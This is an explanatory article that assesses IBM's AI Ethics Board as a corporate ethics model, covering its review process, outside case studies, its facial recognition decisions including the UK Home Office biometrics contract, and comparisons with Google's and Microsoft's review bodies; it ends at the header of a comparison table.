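# Assessments and Criticisms of the IBM AI Ethics Board as a Corporate Ethics Model

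## What is the IBM AI Ethics Board, and what did the World Economic Forum's case study establish?

The IBM AI Ethics Board is an internal committee of executives and senior researchers that governs how IBM, the American technology and consulting company, develops and uses artificial intelligence (AI). It reviews proposed projects that raise ethical concerns, sets company policy on AI ethics and supports staff training in the subject. IBM now calls it the IBM Responsible Technology Board. It is a different body from IBM's board of directors.

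IBM presents the board as an example for other companies to follow. The World Economic Forum, which hosts the annual Davos meeting, made that idea more credible in September 2021, when it and an ethics center at Santa Clara University in California published a case study of IBM's approach. The research and advisory firm Gartner published its own case study in 2023. Much of the board's reputation outside IBM comes from these two documents.

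### How a project reaches the board

IBM's reviews start well below the board. Suppose an IBM consulting team wants to build a system that ranks job applicants for a client. The team first contacts a focal point, an employee in its own business unit who assesses AI projects and passes the harder ones upward. The focal point opens what IBM calls a use case assessment, a review that can attach conditions to a proposed use of AI. *Reflecting on the Five-Year Anniversary of IBM's AI Ethics Board* (IBM, 2024), a white paper, lists some of what the reviewer considers: the type of data behind the technology, who will use it and where, and whether anyone could use it for a harmful second purpose. For the ranking system, a second purpose might be choosing which current employees to lay off.

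*What should an AI ethics governance framework look like?* (Reed, 2024), an article IBM published about Gartner's case study, gives further details of the review. The reviewer asks whether the system could cause harm or violate anyone's rights, whether its handling of data complies with privacy law and industry rules, and whether it fits IBM's principles of fairness, transparency, explainability, robustness and privacy. The reviewer also consults the board's earlier decisions and a list of uses that require its approval.

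If the risk is low, the focal point can settle the matter inside the business unit. An applicant-ranking tool would probably need more review, since the European Union's AI Act treats hiring as a high-risk use. If the risk is higher, the focal point completes a formal risk assessment and sends the case to the board, which can set conditions, which IBM calls guardrails, or refuse. The board has refused at least one request, from a client who wanted customized facial recognition, according to a Reuters article that Euronews ran as *Voice mimicry and mind control* (2021).

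The Policy Advisory Committee, a group of IBM's most senior leaders, oversees the board and helps set the company's strategy and risk tolerance, according to a 2023 article by the board's two co-chairs. That description suggests the committee would influence the ranking system mostly in advance, by deciding how much risk IBM is willing to accept. IBM does not explain in the article or the white paper whether the committee also hears individual cases, or whether a business unit that loses before the board can appeal to it.

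Much therefore depends on the focal point. In *3 lessons from IBM on designing responsible, ethical AI*, their summary of the Forum's case study, Green and Lim (2021) point out that a central board cannot by itself oversee more than 345,000 employees in over 175 countries. Delegation solves that problem and gives the review to someone who understands the project. It also means that an employee of the unit that wants the sale often decides whether the board hears about the project. The list of uses that need approval limits this discretion, but how much depends on the list's contents, which Reed does not reproduce.

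### What kind of board it is

IBM's board is internal, meaning that it consists of the company's own employees, whereas an external board consists of outsiders or is a separate legal body. The members IBM quotes in the 2024 white paper include a research fellow, the chief sustainability officer, a specialist in technology policy, and the general manager in charge of product management for IBM's data and AI software. A manager in that position knows the products far better than an outsider could, but also has a direct stake in selling them.

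According to the Reuters report on Euronews, rights activists argue that companies should not make decisions with wide social consequences on their own, that ethics committees inside companies cannot be truly independent, and that competitive pressure limits how open they can be. Jascha Galaski of the Civil Liberties Union for Europe, an advocacy group, told Reuters that company committees could be better than any other solution if they were transparent and independent, but that this was unrealistic. Galaski preferred external oversight.

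An internal board can make binding decisions or only give advice. IBM's early plans leaned toward advice. Ganapini (2021), in *Responsible Use of Technology*, a summary of the Forum's case study for the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, quotes IBM's original commitment to a board that would "discuss, advise and guide (eventually govern)" the ethical development of AI. By 2024, IBM described the board's mission as "governance and decision-making". The list of uses that require approval also suggests that the board's decisions are binding, because an approval requirement means little if a business unit can go ahead without it.

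The board's decisions probably bind business units, at least for the uses on the list. Whether they bind IBM's top leadership is less clear. The Policy Advisory Committee oversees the board, and the board is not a separate legal entity, so its authority lasts as long as senior management supports it.

### History, chairs and change of name

The board grew out of the work of Francesca Rossi, a computer scientist who joined IBM in 2015 with a mandate to work on AI ethics. Green and Lim recount that Rossi brought together 40 colleagues, and that the group later published a paper, *Learning to trust AI systems*, in which IBM committed to creating an internal AI ethics board.

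IBM dates the board to 2019, but Reuters reported in 2021 that IBM established its ethics committee in 2018. The two dates may describe different stages of one body, though this is a guess. Ganapini writes that Rossi and Christina Montgomery, then IBM's chief privacy officer, had co-chaired the board since 2019, so an earlier committee could have existed under other leaders. Reuters also reported that the board consisted of about 20 department leaders in 2021.

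General Motors hired Montgomery from IBM in May 2025 as its chief privacy and trust officer, and an IBM spokesman would not discuss whether the company planned to name a replacement, according to Bloomberg Law's *GM Hires IBM’s Top AI Governance Lawyer as Ex-Law Head Exits* (2025). IBM's current web page on responsible technology lists Betsy Greytok and Francesca Rossi as the co-chairs. In October 2026, Covato's interview for the Italian news site Formiche, *Chi saprà costruire fiducia vincerà la sfida dell'IA* (2026), gave Rossi's title as IBM's global leader for responsible AI and AI governance.

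In an article on the board's first five years, IBM mentions that the AI Ethics Board is "now named the IBM Responsible Technology Board", but gives neither a date nor a reason for the change. It most likely came after November 2024, because the white paper published that month still uses the old name throughout. The new name drops the word "ethics" and widens the subject from AI to technology in general, and IBM's current statement of the board's mission includes quantum computing. The board's remit was already wider than its old name suggested. Montgomery told Reuters in 2021 that the board had begun to discuss implants and wearable devices that connect computers to the brain, and the 2024 mission statement covered "other technologies" besides AI.

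### The World Economic Forum case study

*Responsible Use of Technology: The IBM Case Study*, which the World Economic Forum wrote with the Markkula Center for Applied Ethics at Santa Clara University, appeared on September 28, 2021. It was the second paper in a series on how organizations put ethics into practice, after one on Microsoft earlier that year. The Forum said it wanted IBM's example to encourage other organizations to adopt similar practices and share their own experience. It also wanted to promote "discussion and evaluation of IBM's methods, tools and experiences", so the paper treats the evaluation of IBM as work that others still have to do.

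Green, who directs technology ethics at the Markkula Center, and Lim, then a fellow at the Forum, drew three lessons from the study. One is that a company should trust its employees to act ethically and equip them to do so. Under this lesson, they describe the structure around the board: the focal points, a network of volunteers who promote responsible technology among their colleagues, and "ethics by design", a design method that IBM requires every business unit to adopt.

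The World Economic Forum's case study also argues that a company has to turn its principles into working tools. It cites as evidence five toolkits from IBM's research division that anyone can use for free. AI Fairness 360 contains 70 metrics for detecting unfair treatment and 10 algorithms for reducing bias. AI Explainability 360 offers eight algorithms that make a model's outputs easier to explain. The Adversarial Robustness Toolbox helps developers defend models against deliberate attack, and AI FactSheets 360 gives them a standard way to document a model. Uncertainty Quantification 360 tests how far developers can rely on a model's predictions.

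The remaining lesson is to aim for influence beyond the company. Green and Lim cite IBM's partnerships with universities, its part in founding the Partnership on AI (a nonprofit coalition of companies and civil society groups), and its support for the Vatican's Rome Call for AI Ethics. They concede that IBM's size lets it spend heavily on these efforts, but say the lessons apply to any organization.

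The case study shows that by 2021 IBM had a structure for reviewing AI, with defined roles and some useful public tools. Many companies had published principles and nothing else. But the case study does not show that the structure worked, because the same description of procedures would fit two companies with the same organization chart, focal points and toolkits but very different practices. One company's board might change or stop a third of the projects it sees, with staff checking afterward that business units kept to the conditions, while the other's approves everything.

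Telling them apart would require knowing how many projects reached the board, how many it altered or refused, whether the business units complied, and whether the finished systems caused less harm than they would have without review. The toolkits raise the same difficulty. A library of 70 fairness metrics contributes to the field, but its existence does not show how many of IBM's own projects used one, or what the team did when a metric gave a poor result. Green and Lim name no project that the board stopped or altered. They also describe IBM and its employees as "committed to developing, deploying and using AI to benefit the world", a claim about intentions that inspecting procedures could not confirm.

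Green and Lim acknowledge the lack of ways to measure successes and failures, which they write might emerge "over time" as more organizations share their experience. In its anniversary white paper three years later, IBM reported that it had trained more than 600 suppliers in technology ethics by the end of 2023 and had catalogued over 60 risks of AI models. The white paper did not give the number of projects the board had reviewed, changed or refused.

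The Markkula Center for Applied Ethics was less careful in its publicity. *Ethics Center, WEF Help Firms Operationalize Ethics in Technology* (2021), its news item from the day of publication, announced "a clear and proven pathway towards responsible, ethical technology". If ways of measuring success did not yet exist, nobody could justifiably call the pathway proven.

### How independent was the case study?

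The same news item refers to "the model that WEF, IBM, and the Ethics Center have created", which makes IBM a co-creator of the thing under study. This may just be loose phrasing by a press office, but IBM and the Forum did have close ties. Arvind Krishna, IBM's chief executive, had co-chaired the Forum's Global AI Action Alliance since January 2021, eight months before the case study came out. Green and Lim list the alliance among the Forum initiatives that IBM works on, but do not mention Krishna's position. Jesus Mantas, an IBM executive and board member, has also spoken of the company's work with the Forum in 2018.

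Some of the paper's early readers also had ties to IBM. The Notre Dame-IBM Technology Ethics Lab, a partnership between the company and the University of Notre Dame, recommended the paper as "an independent case study" and noted that it treats the lab's founding in 2020 as a key moment in IBM's progress on ethics. Ganapini's summary for the Montreal institute credits IBM with taking the lead among private companies, and a disclosure at the top of the page says Ganapini was then collaborating with a research team under Rossi. But the summary also argues that private companies can be fully trustworthy only where there are independent oversight organizations, clear legislation and an informed public.

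These ties affect how much weight the case study's different claims can carry, but they do not show that any finding is false. The factual description is probably sound whoever wrote it, because IBM would gain little by inventing focal points or toolkits, and anyone can download the toolkits. But when readers have no data to check a favorable judgment, its value depends largely on how independent the judge is of the company, and the case study was not very independent of IBM.

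### Gartner, and IBM's use of the case studies

In a case study dated September 20, 2023, Gartner described how broad principles leave project leaders unsure whether a particular use of AI is acceptable, while lawyers and review boards cannot see how the business uses the technology. Gartner offered IBM's focal points as a remedy. Reed reports that the benefits to IBM were ethics review on a larger scale, closer alignment with the company's ethical aims, faster completion of low-risk projects, and a board better prepared for the cases that reach it.

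These gains are mostly administrative, and Reed gives no figures for them. Low-risk projects may move faster because focal points sort cases well or because they approve too many, and only a check on how the approved projects turned out could show which. Gartner also did not claim to have certified anything. The notice accompanying IBM's article on the study states that Gartner endorses no vendor and that its publications are opinions, not statements of fact.

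IBM has drawn stronger conclusions from this material than those stated in it. In its environmental, social and governance report for 2021, IBM wrote that the Forum and the Markkula Center had "recognized IBM as an AI ethics leader" by publishing the case study. For the board's fifth anniversary, IBM published reflections by several members. One of them, John Thomas, who leads teams that build technology for IBM's clients, called the board "a role model and reference" for organizations setting up their own. IBM also sells AI governance software, watsonx.governance, and consulting on the same subject, and its article on the Gartner study promotes both. A good reputation for the board helps sell them, which gives IBM a commercial reason to present the board as a model, whatever the board's merits.

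### Outside scores

IBM scored 95 out of 100 in an outside rating, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), which measures how much companies disclose about their foundation models, the large general-purpose AI systems on which developers build other products. This was the highest score in the index's history, and the average was 40.69. The index team invited 23 companies to report on themselves. Seven did, the team compiled reports on six more, and the companies could respond before the scores became final.

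This score is better evidence than either case study in one respect, because outsiders rated IBM and its competitors on the same published indicators. But it rates IBM as a developer of models, so we can't tell from it whether the board encouraged the company's openness or IBM's researchers and product managers achieved it without the board's help. It also measures disclosure about models, not how the board handles a difficult request from a client.

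## What do the board's known decisions show?

IBM has publicly described only one of the board's decisions on a client's request in any detail, the facial recognition refusal that Montgomery discussed with Reuters in 2021. Two larger episodes also concern facial recognition. In June 2020, Krishna pledged that IBM would stop offering "general purpose" facial recognition, and in 2023 the company won a contract to build a biometrics platform for the British government. The public record does not show what part the board played in either.

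### The fever-screening refusal

Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, a client asked IBM to customize facial recognition to spot fevers and face coverings. The board declined. Montgomery told Reuters, in the report that Euronews ran, that the board thought manual checks would be good enough and would intrude less on privacy, because nobody would keep the photographs in an AI database.

The board asked whether the client could get the same result in a less intrusive way, a test that a legal, accurate and profitable system can still fail.

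The case is some evidence that the board can turn away a paying client. But the account comes from an IBM executive who co-chaired the board, and Reuters did not name the client or say what the work was worth. One case also can't show how often the board refuses.

Montgomery gave another pandemic example in *Ethical AI, Possibility or Pipe Dream?*, a 2022 SecurityWeek interview. She said IBM had been unwilling to develop technology that tracked individuals to make sure they complied with quarantine. She described this as the company's choice and did not mention the board or any client who had asked for such a system. She also said that IBM sometimes limits who can buy a technology or writes restrictions into the contract, but she named no such contract.

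### The 2020 facial recognition pledge

Reuters wrote that IBM announced the end of its facial recognition service six months after the board refused the fever-screening request. Krishna made the announcement on June 8, 2020, which would put the refusal in December 2019, when there was no pandemic to screen for. Most likely the refusal did come first, but in the spring of 2020.

If the board refused the sale before June 8, it gave up business that company policy still allowed. If it refused after that date, it was only applying a policy that the chief executive had already announced.

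Krishna made the pledge in a letter to members of Congress about police reform, two weeks after the murder of George Floyd. He did not mention the board in the letter, which is reprinted in the commentary *IBM takes a stand on race and bias*. Montgomery, the board's co-chair, did not credit it either when she explained the decision to SecurityWeek two years later. She said that IBM had acted on its values, because the technology was not ready for fair use and could be used for mass surveillance. The board may have advised Krishna privately, but Montgomery had an obvious opportunity to say so and did not.

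The influence of outside critics is better documented. Quartz's *Why IBM abandoned its facial recognition program* traces the decision partly to Gender Shades, a 2018 study by the computer scientists Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru. They found that commercial facial recognition software was less accurate for darker-skinned women than for lighter-skinned men, and that IBM's product had the widest gap, at 34.4 percentage points. According to Nation Thailand's *IBM's decision to abandon facial recognition technology fueled by years of debate* (2020), a person familiar with the matter described Krishna's move as the culmination of more than two years of criticism from human rights and privacy advocates.

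The pledge probably cost IBM little. An analyst at the investment research firm Morningstar told the same outlet that facial recognition was a very small part of IBM's business, and Consumer Reports noted that IBM trailed its competitors in the field. The pledge may still have done some good by putting pressure on those competitors. Within days, Amazon suspended police use of its facial recognition software for a year, and Microsoft said it would not sell its own to police departments until there was a federal law.

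News reports made the pledge sound broader than it was. Nation Thailand described an end to all research, development and production, but Krishna wrote, "IBM no longer offers general purpose IBM facial recognition or analysis software." The company planned to keep some related technology, such as face scans that unlock a device. ASIS International's *IBM Discontinues Facial Recognition Business to Advance Racial Equality* cites an Axios report that IBM would keep supporting existing clients. Krishna did not define "general purpose" in the letter, and the term's meaning became important three years later.

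### The Home Office contract

On June 28, 2023, IBM's British subsidiary signed a contract with the Home Office, the UK ministry in charge of immigration and passports, for a system called the Biometrics Matcher Platform. IBM was one of two bidders. The Home Office (2023) valued the contract at £65.7 million in its award notice, but four days later corrected the figure to £54.7 million because the first had included value-added tax. The lower figure covers the initial five-year term and three optional one-year extensions.

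The platform takes over the matching of fingerprints and faces from two older systems, IDENT1 for the police and the Immigration and Asylum Biometrics System. The Home Office divided the work into five stages:

1. IBM takes over the existing platform from the previous supplier, along with searches that compare marks from crime scenes with fingerprints on file.
2. The other police fingerprint searches move to the platform.
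3. The immigration fingerprint and face records move across. This stage puts a face-matching algorithm on the platform, which the Home Office calls "an enabler" for police face matching.
4. Records from the passport office, the settlement scheme for EU citizens and the new border system follow, using the same face algorithm.
5. The platform provides facial matching for law enforcement.

IBM supplies the computing infrastructure and the software that routes each search, applies the workflow rules and connects to the "matching engine software", which compares two faces. The Home Office did not name the engine's maker in the notice, so IBM may be running another company's facial recognition algorithm.

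Other companies work on related parts of the system. Leidos, an American contractor, runs the two older systems and is merging them under a separate ten-year contract, according to PoliticsHome's *Home Office appoints Leidos UK to deliver transformation of its biometrics platform*. Fujitsu won the earlier contract for matching technology in 2018, ID Tech Wire reported.

The initial term covers all of 2025 and 2026 and runs until June 27, 2028, according to the Home Office's contract record. The dates do not show how many stages IBM has completed, or whether police already use the platform to match faces. The Home Office (2024) also agreed to pay IBM £6.0 million for support, from May 2024 to April 2026, of IBM software that its biometric systems still used.

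### Does the contract break the pledge?

Critics say that, with its Home Office platform, IBM is selling what it promised in 2020 to give up. Wilding makes this case in *IBM promised to back off facial recognition*, a report that the British newsroom Liberty Investigates published with The Verge. The report cites the 2020 pledge and a letter that IBM sent to the US Commerce Department that September. In the letter, IBM described one-to-many matching, which compares one photograph with a whole database to identify a person, as the type of facial recognition "most likely to be used for mass surveillance", racial profiling and other violations of human rights. The Home Office platform performs one-to-many matching.

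IBM did make the pledge and write the letter, and it does not deny that the platform searches a database of photographs. But the criticism assumes, without saying so, that IBM promised not to sell a technology to anyone when it called that technology the most open to abuse. The letter was about exports. Shepardson (2020) reported for Reuters, in *IBM Says U.S. Should Adopt New Export Controls on Facial Recognition Systems*, that IBM wanted the United States to keep such systems from repressive governments. IBM had argued in *“Precision Regulation” and Facial Recognition* against banning the whole technology and for restricting its riskier uses and users. A company can hold that view and still sell one-to-many matching to a government it trusts.

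Matt Mahmoudi, a technology researcher at Amnesty International, made the stronger argument to Wilding that no use of one-to-many facial recognition is compatible with human rights law. If he is right, the contract conflicts with the pledge whatever IBM meant by "general purpose", because Krishna also promised not to condone violations of basic human rights. But Mahmoudi's claim is much broader than the British ruling Wilding cites, in which the Court of Appeal found in 2020 that South Wales Police's use of facial recognition had breached privacy rights and equality law. The force paused its use and later resumed it.

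Imtiaz Mufti, an IBM spokesman, denied any conflict. He said IBM still did not offer general-purpose facial recognition, and that the platform helped police and immigration services identify suspects and was "not used in mass surveillance". The platform could not accept video, which a system would typically need to pick out faces in a crowd.

This reply answers some parts of the pledge better than others. Krishna's sentence about products covers "general purpose IBM facial recognition". A platform built for one ministry is easy to distinguish from a product that IBM offers to everyone, especially if another company wrote the algorithm. Montgomery's account supports this narrow reading, since she told SecurityWeek that IBM had stopped selling a general purpose "API", an interface that lets outside developers use a company's software. However, Biometric Update's *IBM facial recognition contract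 provokes debate on specifics, and ‘general purpose’ fear* points out that IBM's policy paper never specifically defined "general purpose". IBM can therefore choose the reading that suits a particular sale.

Krishna's next sentence is harder for IBM to satisfy. In it, he says IBM will not condone racial profiling, mass surveillance or abuses of basic rights, whatever technology makes them possible, and he extends this to facial recognition that other companies sell. Whether IBM meets that standard depends on how the Home Office uses the platform, regardless of who wrote the algorithm. Mufti's point about video only partly settles this, because police could still misuse searches of still photographs, for example by running them mostly on members of one ethnic group.

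Mufti's word "suspects" also describes only some of the people in the database. UKAuthority lists visa, asylum and passport applications among the platform's uses, and most passport applicants are not suspected of anything. The Home Office did not say in the award notice whether police would be able to search those records by face once the fifth stage is complete.

The Home Office has meanwhile moved into live facial recognition, which scans people's faces on camera as they pass. Its Immigration Enforcement arm set rules for its use in October 2026 (McConvey, 2026, *UK sets rules for live facial recognition in immigration enforcement*). If IBM's platform still cannot take in video, the live scanning must run on something else. But IBM's customer is now doing the kind of scanning that IBM said separated mass surveillance from its platform, so the limit on video matters more than it did in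 2023.

The contract probably does not break the pledge as Krishna worded it, unless the Home Office has used the platform for racial profiling. But it does conflict with what IBM later told the public. "In some cases, such as facial recognition, we simply won't sell it," Montgomery said in the SecurityWeek interview, published around September 2022. The Home Office's record gives May 25, 2022, as the competition's closing date. If that was the deadline for companies to ask to take part, as the type of procedure suggests, IBM was already seeking the contract when the interview came out.

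By then the pledge had also disappeared from IBM's website. IBM seems to have removed the post containing Krishna's letter in early 2022, according to archived copies TechSpot found. The reason is unclear, and companies often delete old posts. Mufti restated the commitment in 2023, so the removal does not show that IBM had dropped it.

No public evidence shows that the board reviewed the contract, and Mufti did not mention the board in the statement to Wilding. IBM's use case assessment, which asks about harmful second uses, seems designed for this kind of project. The board could have approved the work on conditions, such as a ban on adding video later, which would show it doing its job. Alternatively, a focal point could have cleared the project without sending it to the board, or senior executives could have decided the matter themselves. In either case, the board would have had no say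 in one of IBM's most sensitive known AI contracts.

### What IBM does not publish

Neither IBM's *Data Summary* for 2024 nor its *Data and Policies* for 2025 has figures for the projects that the board reviewed, approved, changed or refused, though the 2025 report has figures for work-related injuries, carbon monoxide emissions and AI training. IBM's current web page on the board sets out its mission and principles, but doesn't include a charter, minutes or a list of decisions.

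The board publishes mostly white papers. A 2023 paper on foundation models describes their risks and ways to reduce them, and it became the basis for the catalog of AI risks in IBM's governance software. Another argues that AI should support human judgment instead of replacing it, and suggests performance indicators that companies can use to check whether their systems do so. These papers may be useful to other companies, but they state positions rather than report decisions. IBM loses no revenue by publishing a warning about facial recognition, as it would by turning down a facial recognition contract, so only decisions can show whether the board holds to its positions when a client is offering money.

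The number of refusals would not be enough to judge the board. On IBM's website, Greytok and Rossi compare governance to the brakes on a car, which "aren't there to stop us" but make it possible to drive faster. If the board works this way, its influence would come mostly from the conditions it attaches to projects that go ahead. Few refusals could then mean that the board improves projects early, or that it approves nearly everything.

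IBM has plausible reasons for keeping individual cases private. Clients expect confidentiality, and publishing the details of a refusal could reveal a client's plans to its competitors. Employees might also hesitate to bring doubtful projects to the board if they expected the cases to be made public.

Yearly totals would avoid most of these problems. IBM could report how many projects the focal points assessed, how many they sent to the board, and how many of those the board approved, approved with conditions or refused. It could combine any categories so small that outsiders could guess the client. IBM already reports every six months on another sensitive subject, law enforcement inquiries about data, according to its environmental, social and governance report for 2023. Montgomery's account of the fever-screening case also shows that IBM can describe a refusal and the reasons for it without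 naming the client.

Confidentiality is a weaker reason for IBM's silence about the Home Office contract, because the British government has already published the customer's name, the price, the dates and all five stages. IBM could say whether the board reviewed the project and whether it set any conditions without revealing how the system works.

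## How does the board compare with Google's and Microsoft's review bodies?

Google and Microsoft also use internal committees to review sensitive AI projects. Unlike IBM, both have published counts of their reviews. Google's internal committees are a fairer comparison for IBM's board than Google's best-known ethics body, an external council that the company dissolved nine days after announcing it in 2019.

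### Google's external council

On March 26, 2019, Google announced the Advanced Technology External Advisory Council (ATEAC), a group of eight outsiders. *An external advisory council to help advance the responsible development of AI* (Walker, 2019) lists a behavioral economist, a mathematician, two AI researchers, the head of a drone company, a philosopher, a former diplomat and Kay Coles James, president of the conservative Heritage Foundation. The council was to meet four times that year, starting in April, to discuss problems such as facial recognition, and Google planned to publish a summary.

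The council could only advise. Its reports were meant as feedback on Google's projects, according to MIT Technology Review's *Google's AI council faces blowback over a conservative member* (2019), and Walker did not promise that the company would follow them.

O'Brien and Lerman (2019) describe the council's collapse in *Tech titans declare AI ethics concerns*. The economist, Alessandro Acquisti, turned down the invitation within days. More than 2,400 Google employees then signed a petition to remove James over past comments they considered anti-trans and anti-immigrant. Google ended the council on April 4, probably before it had met.

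Critics have used ATEAC as an example of ethics washing, but comparing it with IBM's board is of limited use because ATEAC never had the chance to review anything. It does show a risk that IBM avoids by appointing only employees. Outside members have public reputations and can embarrass the company by refusing to serve. An internal board is easier to keep running, partly because outsiders have no say in who sits on it.

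### Google's internal committees

Google's internal reviews began in 2018, when it adopted its AI Principles. Any team can ask for advice through the AI Principles review process. Reviewers weigh a project's benefits and harms, consult earlier decisions, and decide whether Google should pursue it. A council of senior executives makes decisions that could affect several products.

By December 2018, Google had carried out more than 100 reviews. It reported that most of the projects already fit its principles, and that it had modified some and held back a few, including a general-purpose facial recognition service for developers. IBM gave up its own general-purpose facial recognition product a year and a half later.

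The most detailed cases come from the 2021 Reuters report published by Euronews, in which Montgomery also described IBM's fever-screening refusal. In September 2020, a financial firm asked Google's cloud unit for an AI system to help decide whom to lend money to. The unit expected AI credit scoring to become a market worth billions of dollars a year. Its ethics committee of about 20 managers, social scientists and engineers, known internally as Lemonaid, voted unanimously against the project in October because a system that learned from past lending could repeat past discrimination. The committee also barred all other deals involving creditworthiness until Google could resolve the problem.

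Google's case is better evidence of a working committee than IBM's refusal is, because Google disclosed the vote, the rough size of the market and a rule that applied to later clients, while Montgomery described a single decision and mentioned no wider rule. But Lemonaid told the sales team that the unit hoped to develop credit products someday, so the decision was a postponement.

In 2020, Google's Advanced Technology Review Council, a company-wide panel of more than a dozen top executives and engineers, held back new services that read people's emotions, partly because facial expressions mean different things in different cultures. This is probably the council of senior executives that Google mentions when describing its review process. In 2021, a second cloud committee, Iced Tea, began reviewing a service that Google had been selling since 2015, which sorted photographs of people by joy,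 sorrow, anger and surprise. IBM has not publicly described its board re-examining a product already on sale.

### How Microsoft divides the work

IBM has one board for work that Microsoft splits among several bodies. *How to design an AI ethics board* (Schuett, Reuel and Carlier, 2023) says that Microsoft's Aether Committee (AI, Ethics and Effects in Engineering and Research) advises the company's leaders. The Office of Responsible AI has more direct control. It defines which uses of AI the company restricts, and employees must notify it of any "sensitive use", according to Microsoft's *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework*, a submission to an international reporting scheme.

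Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report 2026*, published in September, counts a project as sensitive if the system could seriously affect someone's legal status or life opportunities, cause significant physical or psychological injury, or restrict human rights. A system that decides which patients get care first would qualify, as would cameras in public spaces that could discourage people from assembling. The office advises teams working on sensitive projects on whether and how to go ahead. IBM's board has a similar list of uses that require its approval, but IBM has not published it.

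The best-documented case concerns Custom Neural Voice, software that can copy a person's voice from a short recording. It could restore speech to people who had lost it, or help someone fake a politician's words. Natasha Crampton, Microsoft's chief responsible AI officer, told Reuters that the Sensitive Uses panel debated it for more than two years and consulted Brad Smith, the company's president. The panel included specialists in human rights, data science and engineering. It approved a full release in February 2021, provided that Microsoft verified the consent of anyone whose voice a customer wanted to copy and that a team including employees trained in the company's AI policy approved each purchase.

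IBM's board can set conditions on its approvals, but IBM has not described a comparable case. An outside researcher could test Microsoft's conditions in the voice case by trying to buy a copied voice without consent and seeing whether Microsoft stops the sale.

All these accounts come from executives responsible for the reviews, and each company chose which cases to discuss.

### What became of Google's committees

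The number of reviews at Google grew quickly after 2021. The *AI Principles Progress Update 2023* reports more than 500 in 2023, over twice as many as in 2022, and most were about adding generative AI to products. Google was also merging this work into its general business risk management. It described the cloud unit's responsible AI team as helping customers manage their own risks, which is different from voting on whether to accept a customer's project.

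The central team that checked projects against the principles broke up soon afterward. In early 2024 its founder, Jen Gennai, left the team, and Google moved 90% of the team's staff to trust and safety, according to Digital Watch's *Google restructures its responsible AI innovation team*. A spokesperson said the work would continue in a stronger form but declined to give details, according to a Wired excerpt in OODA Loop's *Google Splits Up a Key AI Ethics Watchdog*.

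By February 2026, Google was describing a different structure in its *Progress Report*. A Launch Review forum at Google DeepMind, the company's main AI lab, approves the release of new models, while other forums and central risk reviewers handle applications. A council that includes senior managers and directors of Alphabet, Google's parent company, advises on the long-term effects of artificial general intelligence.

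Google's description of these forums does not mention Lemonaid, Iced Tea or the Advanced Technology Review Council, though they may survive under other names. The forums cover launches of Google's own models and applications, so it is unclear who, if anyone, now does Lemonaid's job of reviewing deals with individual clients, which is the closest match to the work of IBM's board.

Google has also moved its safety staff more than once. In April 2024, it announced in *Building for our AI future* that it was moving responsible AI teams from its research division to DeepMind to bring them closer to the people building the models. In August 2026, DIGITIMES reported in *Google moves AI safety team into global affairs in DeepMind overhaul* that Google was transferring about 90 people who worked on AI responsibility from DeepMind to the division that handles lobbying and public policy.

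Their work included testing models for nuclear, biological and chemical risks. Some feared losing access to the developers of Gemini, Google's main AI model, and asked to stay at DeepMind, but Google refused, according to a Wall Street Journal report relayed in Blueprint for Free Speech's *Google shakeup sparks fears over AI safety*. Google replied that bringing its responsibility teams together would strengthen their influence on safety. These employees test models but do not decide on launches, so the move affects Google's reviewers mainly through the quality of the evidence they receive.

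### The revised AI Principles

Google changed its review standards as well as its reviewers. Its 2018 principles listed four kinds of AI it would not build: technology likely to cause overall harm, weapons, surveillance that violated internationally accepted norms, and anything whose purpose violated international law and human rights. Google removed the list on February 4, 2025, as Fortune (2025) reported.

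Google's *Responsible AI*, the blog post announcing the revision, replaced the old principles with three tenets: bold innovation, responsible development and deployment, and collaborative progress. It cited global competition for AI leadership and argued that democracies should lead. Google still promises human oversight, due diligence and respect for "widely accepted principles of international law and human rights" (quoted in SiliconANGLE, 2025). The Office of Senator Markey, a Massachusetts Democrat, objected to Google's "vague language".

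Google can reasonably say that some of the old commitments remain, since most illegal surveillance would also violate human rights, but no similar commitment replaces the ban on weapons. A reviewer in 2024 could reject a weapons project by citing the list, while a reviewer today would have to argue that its risks outweighed its benefits. Alex Turner, a former DeepMind researcher who fought Google's AI deal with the Pentagon from inside the company, writes in *Why I Left Google DeepMind* that DeepMind chief executive Demis Hassabis insisted the principles "haven't changed".

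IBM's board is vulnerable to the same problem because it judges projects against principles that IBM wrote and can rewrite. A change in IBM's leadership could therefore weaken the board's decisions without altering its membership or procedures.

### Microsoft's published figures

Microsoft's 2026 report is the third in an annual series. The company has processed more than 1,900 Sensitive Uses submissions since 2019. Between July 2025 and June 2026, it processed over 450 of these and reviewed nearly 2,500 generative AI products and features before release. Employees answer a short set of factual questions about a product, and software then assigns the requirements the product must meet. At IBM, focal points do this sorting. They can use more judgment than the software, but they belong to the business unit that wants the project.

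More than 30% of the 450 Sensitive Uses cases involved AI agents or similar systems that act with some autonomy. Nearly 30% involved custom systems for particular customers, the cases most like IBM's consulting work. About a fifth of those systems were for healthcare and life sciences, and a tenth were for financial services.

Microsoft's reviewers handle 450 cases a year, or almost nine a week, which suggests that the two-year debate over voice copying was exceptional. But Microsoft's account of the Sensitive Uses program sorts the cases by technology and industry, not by outcome, so the breakdown doesn't show how many the reviewers refused, if any. In 2023, Microsoft said it had declined to build and deploy certain applications, according to Biometric Update's *Microsoft outlines approach to regulating risks of its biometric tech*.

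Smith and Kevin Scott, the chief technology officer, supervise the work by leading a Responsible AI Council that meets quarterly. The program's leaders also regularly brief a committee of Microsoft's board of directors. Aether does not appear in this part of the report, so its current role is unclear.

### Two promises about facial recognition

Microsoft's limit on police use of facial recognition is much easier to check than IBM's pledge. In 2023, a Microsoft spokeswoman referred Wilding to a web page on Azure AI Face, the company's facial recognition service. According to the page, Microsoft's policy prohibits use "by or for state or local police in the US". The rule specifies the product, the customers and the country, and the words "or for" also cover contractors working for the police. If a police department in Ohio used the service, Microsoft would have trouble denying that someone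 had broken the rule.

Because Krishna's pledge left "general purpose" undefined, IBM could sign the Home Office contract and still say it had kept the pledge. In its 2018 principles, Google told reviewers to consider whether it was supplying a general-purpose tool or building a custom system, presumably because a company is more responsible for a system it builds for one customer's purpose. IBM's pledge, by contrast, restricts general-purpose products and leaves more room for custom ones.

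Microsoft's rule is clearer than IBM's promise but not stricter in every respect. It does not cover American federal agencies or police in other countries, and it would not have stopped Microsoft from bidding for the Home Office contract. IBM's promise to oppose mass surveillance and racial profiling applies everywhere and to every vendor's technology. A company that wanted to copy the better part of each would write a rule as precise as Microsoft's that applies as widely as IBM's promise.

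### The three companies side by side

| Company | Members | Who can overrule the body | Known refusals | Regular public figures | Changes since 2021 |
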